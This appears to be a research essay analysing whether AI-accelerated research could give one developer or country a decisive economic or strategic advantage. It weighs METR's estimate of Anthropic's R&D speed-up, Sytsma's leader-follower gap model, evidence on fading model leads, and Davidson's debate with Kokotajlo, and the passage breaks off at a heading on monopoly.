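In *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the two views were less opposed than they seemed. Even if progress was gradual and involved many projects, he thought one project could end up dominant if progress was fast compared with the length of its lead. An army from 1940, with its tanks and bombers, would have crushed one from 1910. If technology advanced 30 times faster than it did then, a one-year lead would be equivalent to that 30-year gap.

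Kokotajlo later wrote that one of the post's main arguments was flawed. One weakness of this kind of reasoning is that it assumes leads stay the same length while everything else speeds up. If hiring, spying and reverse engineering also became 30 times faster, a one-year lead would shrink to 12 days.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over research at the leading American developer within about two years. He later moved his forecasts back, then earlier again. The AI Futures Project, the group he leads, reported in 2026 that his median date for AI that can do all of a developer's coding was now earlier than his previous estimate of late 2029. These revisions concern when AI will start to speed up its own development, and are little evidence of how far ahead that would put the leader.

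### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence that the loop has started. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

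Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

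The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

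The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 does not prove that Anthropic's lead is growing. METR's explanations for it concern measurement, and METR did not examine any other developer from the inside. If OpenAI and Google had also doubled their pace, Anthropic's lead in months would be unchanged.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. One candidate is the reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of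 progress and attributed it to reasoning models. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while even if AI did not invent it.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing capacity between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed all of this, and also that a member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period.

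The result surprised some well-informed people, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A finding that contradicts readers' expectations is somewhat more credible than one that confirms them, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

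### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)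 agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic then told prospective shareholders on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In a further amendment to its share filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra had concluded four days earlier that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

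A company selling shares may benefit if investors believe its AI is speeding up its research. But meeting the threshold also brings extra safety requirements, and the earlier public statement leaned the other way. Together with METR's estimate, the filing is good evidence that the feedback is real, but much weaker evidence that it will strengthen.

### Chips, experiments and harder ideas

AI research needs both ideas and chips to run experiments, so faster researchers do not speed up progress in proportion. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which multiply the effect of that compute. Cotra estimates that better methods would have to arrive three times as fast to double the total pace of progress if they supplied half of past progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

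Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments are equally important to finding better methods. In the simple formula economists use, output grows with the square root of labour when the number of chips stays the same. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much research work. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to around ten times.

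Consistent with this, Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But surveys like this are unreliable. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) cited its own research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

The same formula provides an argument against an explosion. If labour grows a hundredfold and the number of chips does not change, discoveries come only ten times as fast. In the earlier model, r would then have to exceed 2, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. The usual reply is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. A better AI researcher may also choose more informative experiments.

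Chips are expensive for now. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term contracts, and made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Its total spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, are around $895 billion. So the company whose acceleration METR measured still depends on suppliers for compute, one of the two things its research needs.

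Some experiments also take a long time however quickly the researchers think. Critics of *AI 2027* often cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that does not speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* is one example. A project with 60 days of human work and 40 days of waiting for computers takes 100 days. If AI does the work ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days, so research is only 2.2 times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the project would still take 40 days.

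But AI can shorten the waiting time by stopping a failing experiment early or testing an idea on a smaller model first. If that halved the wait in the example, the project would take 26 days and research would be almost four times as fast. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so skeptics have little to examine.

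Diminishing returns are the hardest objection to answer. Cotra points out that a developer that has doubled its pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Supporters reply that it will grow, since each new model is a better researcher than the last. Both effects exist, but METR's data cover only about a year of acceleration, too short a period to show which will be larger. If the old doubling time was six months, a pace that doubles once and then stays there would raise the value of a three-month lead from a factor of 1.4 to 2, which is far from dominance.

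### Rivals and leaks

Rivals will probably accelerate too. A developer three months behind should reach the same stage of automation about three months later, and perhaps sooner if it can buy access to the leader's model and use it for its own research. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes steep competition between companies or countries as probably the biggest cause of progress in 2025. If so, a leader far ahead of its rivals would lose some of the pressure that drove its progress.

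Cotra's argument already assumes that rivals accelerate later, and the factor of 8 remains after they do. The argument fails only if rivals accelerate at nearly the same time as the leader. This could happen if the acceleration came from something every developer received at once, such as a new generation of chips or a published method.

Leaks are a stronger objection because they shorten the lead itself. If capability doubles every month and the leader's methods reach its rival after one month instead of three, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 instead of 8. If a spy steals the trained model, the lead might disappear in a day, although the thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

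If Bostrom is right that AI projects would lose fewer secrets, automation would partly offset this. Anthropic's redactions, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", suggest that it believes it has secrets worth keeping. But if rivals could use its methods after reading a few pages of a report, a departing engineer could also carry those methods to them.

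The leader could also choose to slow down. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will not do so alone. A developer worried about safety has a reason to use some of its lead for testing, but it has less time for this if a rival is three months behind and accelerating.

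### Models the public has not seen

Release dates can hide a lead. If two developers release equally good models on the same day, but one has used its model for research for four months and the other for one, the first may be three months ahead even though they would look tied to outsiders.

The time between developing a model and releasing it to the public has varied a good deal. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It announced its o3 reasoning model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Developers don't regularly publish these dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the typical gap is now.

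Unreleased models affect METR's result. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding internal models makes that argument much harder to defend, and it raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says developers run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing capacity as ordinary users. The figure is loose, but it means that even after a release, the developer can get much more research out of the model than a customer can.

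Cotra would stop developers from keeping their best research models to themselves by requiring them to sell any model that they use internally.

### Faster and slower forecasts

Many forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a few years, but their estimates vary widely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a probability of over 60 per cent that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the same date at slightly under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent. Both estimates predate METR's assessment. Mowshowitz reports that, after the assessment, the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude might lead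 the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

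Erdil and Clark may disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because Clark's forecast does not require an explosion. Someone who accepts Clark's 60 per cent and gives automated research a one in three chance of setting off an explosion that quickly would arrive at Erdil's 20 per cent. The remaining disagreement would be about chips, experiments and diminishing returns.

The economic argument also depends on the dates. If the explosion comes in 2027, the developer that benefits will probably be one of the three that lead today. If full automation takes until 2040, today's leader would first have to keep its lead through 14 years of leaks, new entrants and price competition.

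## When does an early lead grow, and when does it fade?

Technological leads usually fade. Britain once led the world in machinery and the United States in semiconductors, and both lost their dominance as the technology spread and further improvements became harder to find. RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma gives these examples in a short article, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, and asks what would have to be true for AGI to break the pattern.

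Sytsma (2026) studies this question with a mathematical model of a leader and a follower, in a full report also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Both are whole economies, such as the United States and China, rather than companies. The results don't automatically apply to a developer, because companies and countries guard their technology, raise money and defend their positions differently.

### Three gaps

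The model tracks gaps in technology (how productive each unit of work is), deployment (how widely the economy uses AI) and hardware (the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI). Sytsma assumes AGI can do any human job, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, about 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and about 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. When a gap doubles, the ratio is squared, so a leader with twice as much as the follower has four times as much after one doubling of the gap and sixteen times as much after two.

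If Δx is the technology gap, Δz the deployment gap, Δh the hardware gap and Δy the gap in income per person, the three equations are:

Yearly change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

Yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Yearly change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The other symbols have these meanings:

- φ, ξ and ψ (phi, xi and psi) are temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware. They last between three months and two years and then fade away.
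- λx, λz and λh (lambda-x and so on) are the rates at which each gap changes because of its own size. A negative value means that the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader. At −0.14 it halves about every five years. A positive value means that the gap feeds on itself.
- β (beta) is how much the leader's technology improves because it uses AI more widely and learns from the experience.
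- ρ (rho) is how much better technology leads to wider use.
- τ (tau) is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back.
- μ (mu) is how much a lead in income speeds up the growth of a lead in hardware.

The model uses the smaller of the two gaps, min(Δz, Δh), because an economy learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run. The τ term is zero unless deployment exceeds hardware.

Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as factories and offices. If investment responds quickly, the income gap equals Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when hardware limits deployment. If investment responds slowly, only 70 per cent of this gap appears at first, and the rest follows as capital grows. For example, a combined gap of 1 makes the leader about twice as rich at first and 2.7 times as rich once its capital has grown. With ample hardware, slow investment doesn't affect whether the gap eventually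 widens.

### The conditions for a widening gap

Once the head starts have faded, the remaining terms determine how the gap changes. If λx is positive, the gap widens for any combination of the other values that Sytsma considers. This is his version of an intelligence explosion.

A gap can also widen when λx is negative. If hardware is ample, this happens when

β × ρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of a loop in which better technology leads to wider use and wider use leads to better technology. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel, and others call it the data flywheel. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. (Both lambdas are negative here, so their product is positive.)

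If hardware is scarce, wider use has to wait for more chips, and the condition becomes

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

In this loop, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses the hardware to run more AI, learns from running it, and earns still more. A chip shortage slows the leader but can also protect it, because a poorer follower can afford fewer chips.

Sytsma gives illustrative values for several cases. Putting them into the two conditions gives these results:

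| Case | Ample hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, widens | 0.09 > 0.02, widens |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, widens | 0.01 < 0.015, closes |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, closes |

In the "development flywheel" case, β and ρ are both 0.9 and all three lambdas are −0.2. If the technology gap stays at 1, it adds 0.9 a year to the deployment gap. Decay removes a fifth of the deployment gap each year, so the deployment gap settles at 4.5. Likewise, a deployment gap held at 1 supports a technology gap of 4.5. One pass through the loop therefore multiplies a gap by about 20.

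In the "scaling wall" case, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and the lambdas are −0.25. A technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of only 0.4, which supports a technology gap of 0.08, so each pass through the loop loses 92 per cent of the lead.

Scarce hardware can slow a lead's growth even when it doesn't stop it. With the flywheel values and fast investment, the gap eventually doubles about once a year if hardware is ample, but only about every four and a half years if it is scarce. In the "stable gap" case, scarcity turns a growing lead into one that slowly fades.

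### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He divided them into eight groups of 500, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment.

In each group, 20 to 24 per cent of the runs converge, meaning the lead eventually disappears. In another 39 to 62 per cent, the leader becomes at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. The rest diverge more slowly. Longer head starts and faster investment make the hundredfold gap more common but hardly affect how many runs converge.

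If a leader and a follower start with equal incomes, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to be a hundred times the follower's after 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income every year. This is the kind of economic advantage RAND calls decisive.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it mainly through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely acts alone because growing deployment soon runs short of hardware, and reinvestment then becomes the main driver. According to Sytsma's article, the median time to reach a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

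### How the ranges shape the results

Sytsma presents these percentages as a map of what could happen under deep uncertainty, not as probabilities for the real world. They depend heavily on the ranges he used, especially the one for λx, which he drew evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Since 62.5 per cent of that range is above zero, the same share of draws has self-reinforcing technology by construction. A lead can disappear only if λx is negative, so no more than about 37.5 per cent of the runs could have converged, whatever the other values were.

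About 2,500 draws had a positive λx, meaning that technology was self-reinforcing, and 78 per cent of these led to a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 had a negative λx, and only 5 or 6 per cent of these led to such a gap, while 56 per cent converged. If self-reinforcing technology has a 20 per cent chance and the rest of the model is right, the chance of a hundredfold gap is about 20 per cent, compared with 51 per cent across all the draws.

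The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research quadruples this rate, adding three times the original, that half of the progress matters for the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after rivals have copied what they can. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53, which he rounds down.

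But this calculation gives how much faster the leader's technology grows than the follower's. In the technology equation, that difference in growth rates is λx × Δx, which equals λx only when Δx is 1. Suppose the leader starts with a technology gap of 0.25, which makes its technology 28 per cent better than the follower's. If the gap grows by a steady 0.5 a year, the leader's technology is about 190 times as good after ten years. If the gap instead grows in proportion to its size, with λx at 0.5, the leader's technology is more than ten thousand trillion times as good.

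Even if technology grew at a steady continuous rate of 0.5 a year, the leader would be a hundredfold ahead within ten years, but only if the follower failed to automate its own research in that time. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If China automated AI research seven months after the United States and then progressed at the same pace, American technology would be only about a third better at that growth rate.

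If the explosion had a ceiling, the follower would eventually approach it too, so λx would not stay positive for 20 years either. Sytsma's equations have no ceiling and keep every rate constant. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

Sytsma had no data from which to estimate β and ρ, so he drew both evenly from 0 to 1 to avoid excluding anything important. This makes a strong flywheel the normal case, even though the choice seems neutral. When λx is negative, the largest value that λx × λz can take in his ranges is 0.108. The product of β and ρ is above that in about 65 per cent of draws. With ample hardware, those draws would produce a widening gap even if technology and deployment leads faded as fast as his ranges allow.

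The label "diverging" also covers some mild outcomes. In the 28 per cent of runs where the gap widens without reaching a hundredfold, the leader is on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. The follower would still have plenty of time and money to respond, so it seems premature to call the leader's advantage decisive.

The model leaves out political responses. It has no third countries, so weaker economies can't pool their chips or jointly refuse to supply the leader. It also leaves out trade in AI services between the two economies, although a follower that could buy the leader's AI would immediately narrow the deployment gap. Sytsma acknowledges these omissions. Most of them probably make dominance look more likely than it is, though third countries could also ally with the leader.

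### Slowing the leader down

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could use once the leader was five times as rich. One, "full-stack denial", restricts advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its data centres. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

Strong denial prevented 11.5 per cent of the hundredfold gaps that involved an intelligence explosion and 92.8 per cent of those that did not. Weaker denial prevented 3 per cent and 30.1 per cent respectively. Even strong containment prevented only 0.8 per cent and 19.3 per cent.

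The difference is plausible, because a policy that limits chips and customers does little to stop technology from improving itself. But it also depends on Sytsma's definition of "strong" denial, which lowers λx by just 0.06. The positive values he sampled go up to 0.50, so technology usually remains self-reinforcing. A treaty or an attack that halted the leader's automated research would lower λx much further, but Sytsma did not simulate one. The 92.8 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs.

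Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for explosions. In those cases, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower acts early enough, but only 11.5 per cent if it waits until the leader is five times as rich. Without an explosion, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and a stronger policy helps a great deal.

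Sytsma's policy would also be difficult to carry out. The United States is the current leader, having developed every frontier model since 2023, and it is also the country restricting exports of advanced chips. A follower that depends on the leader's suppliers has few ways to deny the leader anything. China could restrict materials or components, but the policy assumes that the follower can slow the leader's research, hardware and learning all at once.

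### From economies to companies

To apply the model to developers, one could treat the leader and follower as two companies and replace national income with revenue. The loops would be the same, but some of the rates would be very different.

Technical leads fade much faster between companies. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) combined test scores with weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where people who build applications buy access to models. It found that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, its lead halves in 12 to 17 months (a decay rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year). The fastest decay in Sytsma's simulations, 0.30 a year, halves a lead in about 28 months.

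With a decay rate of 0.6 for technology and the other values unchanged, the gap in the "stable gap" case closes even with ample hardware, because 0.08 is less than 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The gap in the "development flywheel" case still widens. But the measured decay already includes the effect of anything the leader learned from its customers while ahead. If developers had a flywheel that strong, their leads should have grown, but so far they have shrunk.

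Leaderboard data also suggest that early leads fade. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that on LM Arena, formerly the LMSYS leaderboard, the gap between the best model and the tenth-best fell by 53 per cent between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap to the fiftieth-best fell by 66 per cent. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For each additional ten points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category such as coding, its next release tended to gain 4.8 points more in that category.

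Some of this convergence may come from how LM Arena works. As answers improve, voters may stop noticing which is better, and the scores would then converge even if the models' abilities did not. A narrowing gap between the first- and fiftieth-ranked models is also weak evidence about whether the second-ranked model can catch the first.

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A developer can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own best model with a better one. Still, Sytsma's shortest head start, three months, seems closer to current competition between developers than his longest, two years.

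These measurements mostly come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and AI has only recently begun to speed it up. Developers have had millions of users for years, so how quickly past leads faded is good evidence against a strong data flywheel. It is much weaker evidence against self-reinforcing technology, which may only now be starting.

An early lead is also harder to keep when several developers are close behind, because the leader has to stay ahead of whichever one improves fastest, and customers who dislike its prices can switch. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, reports that the largest provider on OpenRouter has only 19 per cent of usage, although the United States and China together account for almost all of the leading models. So the United States and China could pull away from the rest of the world, or one from the other, without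 any single company becoming dominant.

### Learning from users

The data flywheel favours one developer only if use improves its models in ways that rivals can't match. *Echo* (2026), which proposes a method for training models on data from their use, argues that this happens because professionals expose an AI system to rare problems and company-specific rules that do not appear on the internet. In its account, a model that learns from these attracts more professionals, who provide more data. *Echo* calls the result a "self-reinforcing Strategic Moat", but it is arguing for its own method and does not measure the effect.

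How long such an advantage lasts depends on how soon firms stop learning from deployment. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models two firms whose products improve as customers use them, such as makers of warehouse robots. The firms decide how much to deploy and whether to pool their data. Each firm gains from the other's data, but pooling also raises both firms' output, which lowers the price. With enough competition, a firm may do better by keeping its data to itself.

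The loss from sharing is large and lasting if the product would keep improving with far more data than one firm can collect, and small if improvement levels off early. Suppose a robot's productivity is N/(N + k), where N is its hours of experience, and the leader has 2 million hours to the follower's 1 million. If k is 10 million, learning has barely begun, and the leader's robots are 83 per cent more productive. If k is 100,000, both firms have learned nearly everything they can, and the leader's robots are only 5 per cent more productive.

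Sytsma's β is constant, which assumes that learning never levels off. That may be reasonable for a robot that is still learning to handle unfamiliar objects, but it seems to overstate how much a chatbot that has already answered billions of ordinary questions will keep learning.

ChatGPT has more than four times as many users as Anthropic's Claude, yet Anthropic's best model ranks slightly above OpenAI's. This is rough evidence against the idea that consumer chat use improves models enough to greatly extend a developer's lead. It isn't evidence against a similar effect from professional use, because Anthropic sells more model access to businesses than anyone else. Its coding customers may provide more useful data than a much larger number of casual users.

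### Reinvesting in hardware

The hardware loop is easier to see in the industry. The June 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 was released.

Companies can also reinvest far more of their income than countries can. Sytsma's highest value for μ represents an economy that puts an extra 10 per cent of GDP into AI infrastructure, which he compares to a wartime mobilisation. Anthropic has committed to spend about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It will spend the money over many years and expects to grow, but no government could commit a comparable share of GDP to chips.

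Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that a developer could still be buying chips with the proceeds of a technical lead after most of that lead had gone. A leading model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of what it loses. But the extra revenue that a developer gains by jumping ahead shows no measurable decline within a year, because its later models keep earning it.

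However, the loop is weaker among companies than among countries. In Sytsma's model, once the head start is over, only higher income can sustain a lead in hardware. But a company that is behind can buy chips with money from investors who expect it to catch up, as xAI did, or from another business, as Google does. The leader's revenue keeps such rivals from buying chips only if it is large enough to outbid them.

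OpenRouter's data are also limited evidence here, because its customers can switch models by changing one line of code, while a bank that has spent months testing a model will move more slowly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading American laboratories had only 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, although their total usage kept rising. Traffic is measured in tokens, but a developer's share of profit matters more for the hardware loop.

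### Measuring which way a lead is going

To tell whether a lead is growing, Sytsma suggests watching the loops themselves, and several of his quantities have measurable counterparts. Waiting for a large income gap would be a poor test, because by then the loops would have been running for years.

To estimate λx, researchers could repeat Zhang and colleagues' test every few months. If leads that used to halve in a year started taking two years to halve, and then stopped shrinking, that would mean technology was becoming self-reinforcing. Researchers would need to measure the gap in capability as well as in months, because when progress speeds up, the same lag in months can mean a larger gap in capability.

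Comparing acceleration inside several developers would also help. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, but λx depends on whether one developer is speeding up more than the others.

The useful comparison for estimating β is between developers with similar computing power but different numbers of users. Developers could run a cleaner test by training two versions of a model, one with customer data and one without, and publishing the difference. They have little commercial reason to do so, especially if the difference is large.

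Demand provides a rough guide to ρ. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another, a gap of about a year's progress, gets around 15 times as much use at the same price. By the same estimate, a three-month lead would roughly double a model's use. The effect is stronger in programming and much weaker in trivia. About half of customers' response to a better model occurs within five and a half weeks, so a developer can win a market quickly and lose it just as quickly to a rival's next model.

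The price of renting chips indicates which of Sytsma's conditions applies. If chips are cheap and easy to find, deployment can grow freely and the flywheel condition applies. Chips are scarce now, judging by the premium Anthropic pays for short-term capacity and Epoch AI's estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, so the condition with μ probably applies for now.

Researchers could estimate μ by tracking how each developer's computing capacity changes after its revenue rises, and whether its rivals' capacity keeps pace. If one developer's share of the world's AI chips rose year after year while its technical lead stayed at three months, the hardware loop would be working without an intelligence explosion. Leaderboards and release dates would not show this, because the models would still look evenly matched.

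## Could one company come to own most of the world's capital?

A developer could own most of the world's AI chips but very little of its other capital. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, estimates that the world's productive physical capital is worth around $400 trillion. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he asks whether the leader in AI could become bigger than everyone else combined just by growing faster. Most of the essay is about countries, but an appendix applies the argument to a single company.

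### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern by letting an economy turn output into workers. The economy could build robots, and chips to run AI, and use the extra output they produce to build more of both. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger.

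He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output. If k is 0.001, an economy that produces 60 units starts out growing at 6 per cent a year, and one that produces 40 units starts at 4 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
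|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

By year 15 the larger economy is growing 60 per cent a year and the smaller one 10 per cent. The larger economy's share passes 99 per cent after about 16.6 years, a month before its output becomes infinite under the equation. No real economy can have infinite output, so the equation could hold only until physical limits slowed growth. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

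### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

The equation treats each economy as if it grew alone. If the United States has 25 per cent of world output and all the other countries trade with one another, together they form an economy with 75 per cent, which by the same equation outgrows the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI might let the United States produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Multiplying the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by eight changes it from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a 73 per cent share. The calculation uses the ratio because a 25 per cent share cannot itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies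 together already produce more than half of world output.

No country is self-sufficient. The United States, for example, relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print advanced chips, and would have to repeat ASML's research to replace them. But if breaking off trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, shares of world output would stay the same, so a country with more than half would still have more than half. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months, and if it doubled every month, in about seven weeks. A country might accept that loss, or threaten to break off trade to get better terms.

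A coalition might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the other 25. Davidson doubts this would deter a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can stop parts of it from breaking away.

### Diffusion

Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that technology spreads, since a follower can copy what the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technology. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. A rival that obtained a single advanced robot could also take it apart to learn how to copy it.

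Trade would also spread the technology abroad. AGI would give the leading country an enormous supply of cognitive work, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are in other countries. American companies would often make the most money by having their AI teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban its companies from making very profitable sales, and Chinese companies might make those sales instead.

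Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip export restrictions in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Kokotajlo disagrees in a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. One weakness of his 2019 argument about technological leads was that copying might speed up along with everything else. He replies that people would still copy at human speed. If the leader's AI made progress 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He adds that leaks would become rarer, because no human would know the important secrets.

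Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too and could use it to copy the leader. But he accepted that a six-month lead during a fast intelligence explosion might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying could then be too slow. The followers would get equally good AI once the explosion ended, and they could still catch up if building the new industry took many more years. So the two men disagree mainly about how quickly robots could build more robots.

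### A company with a monopoly

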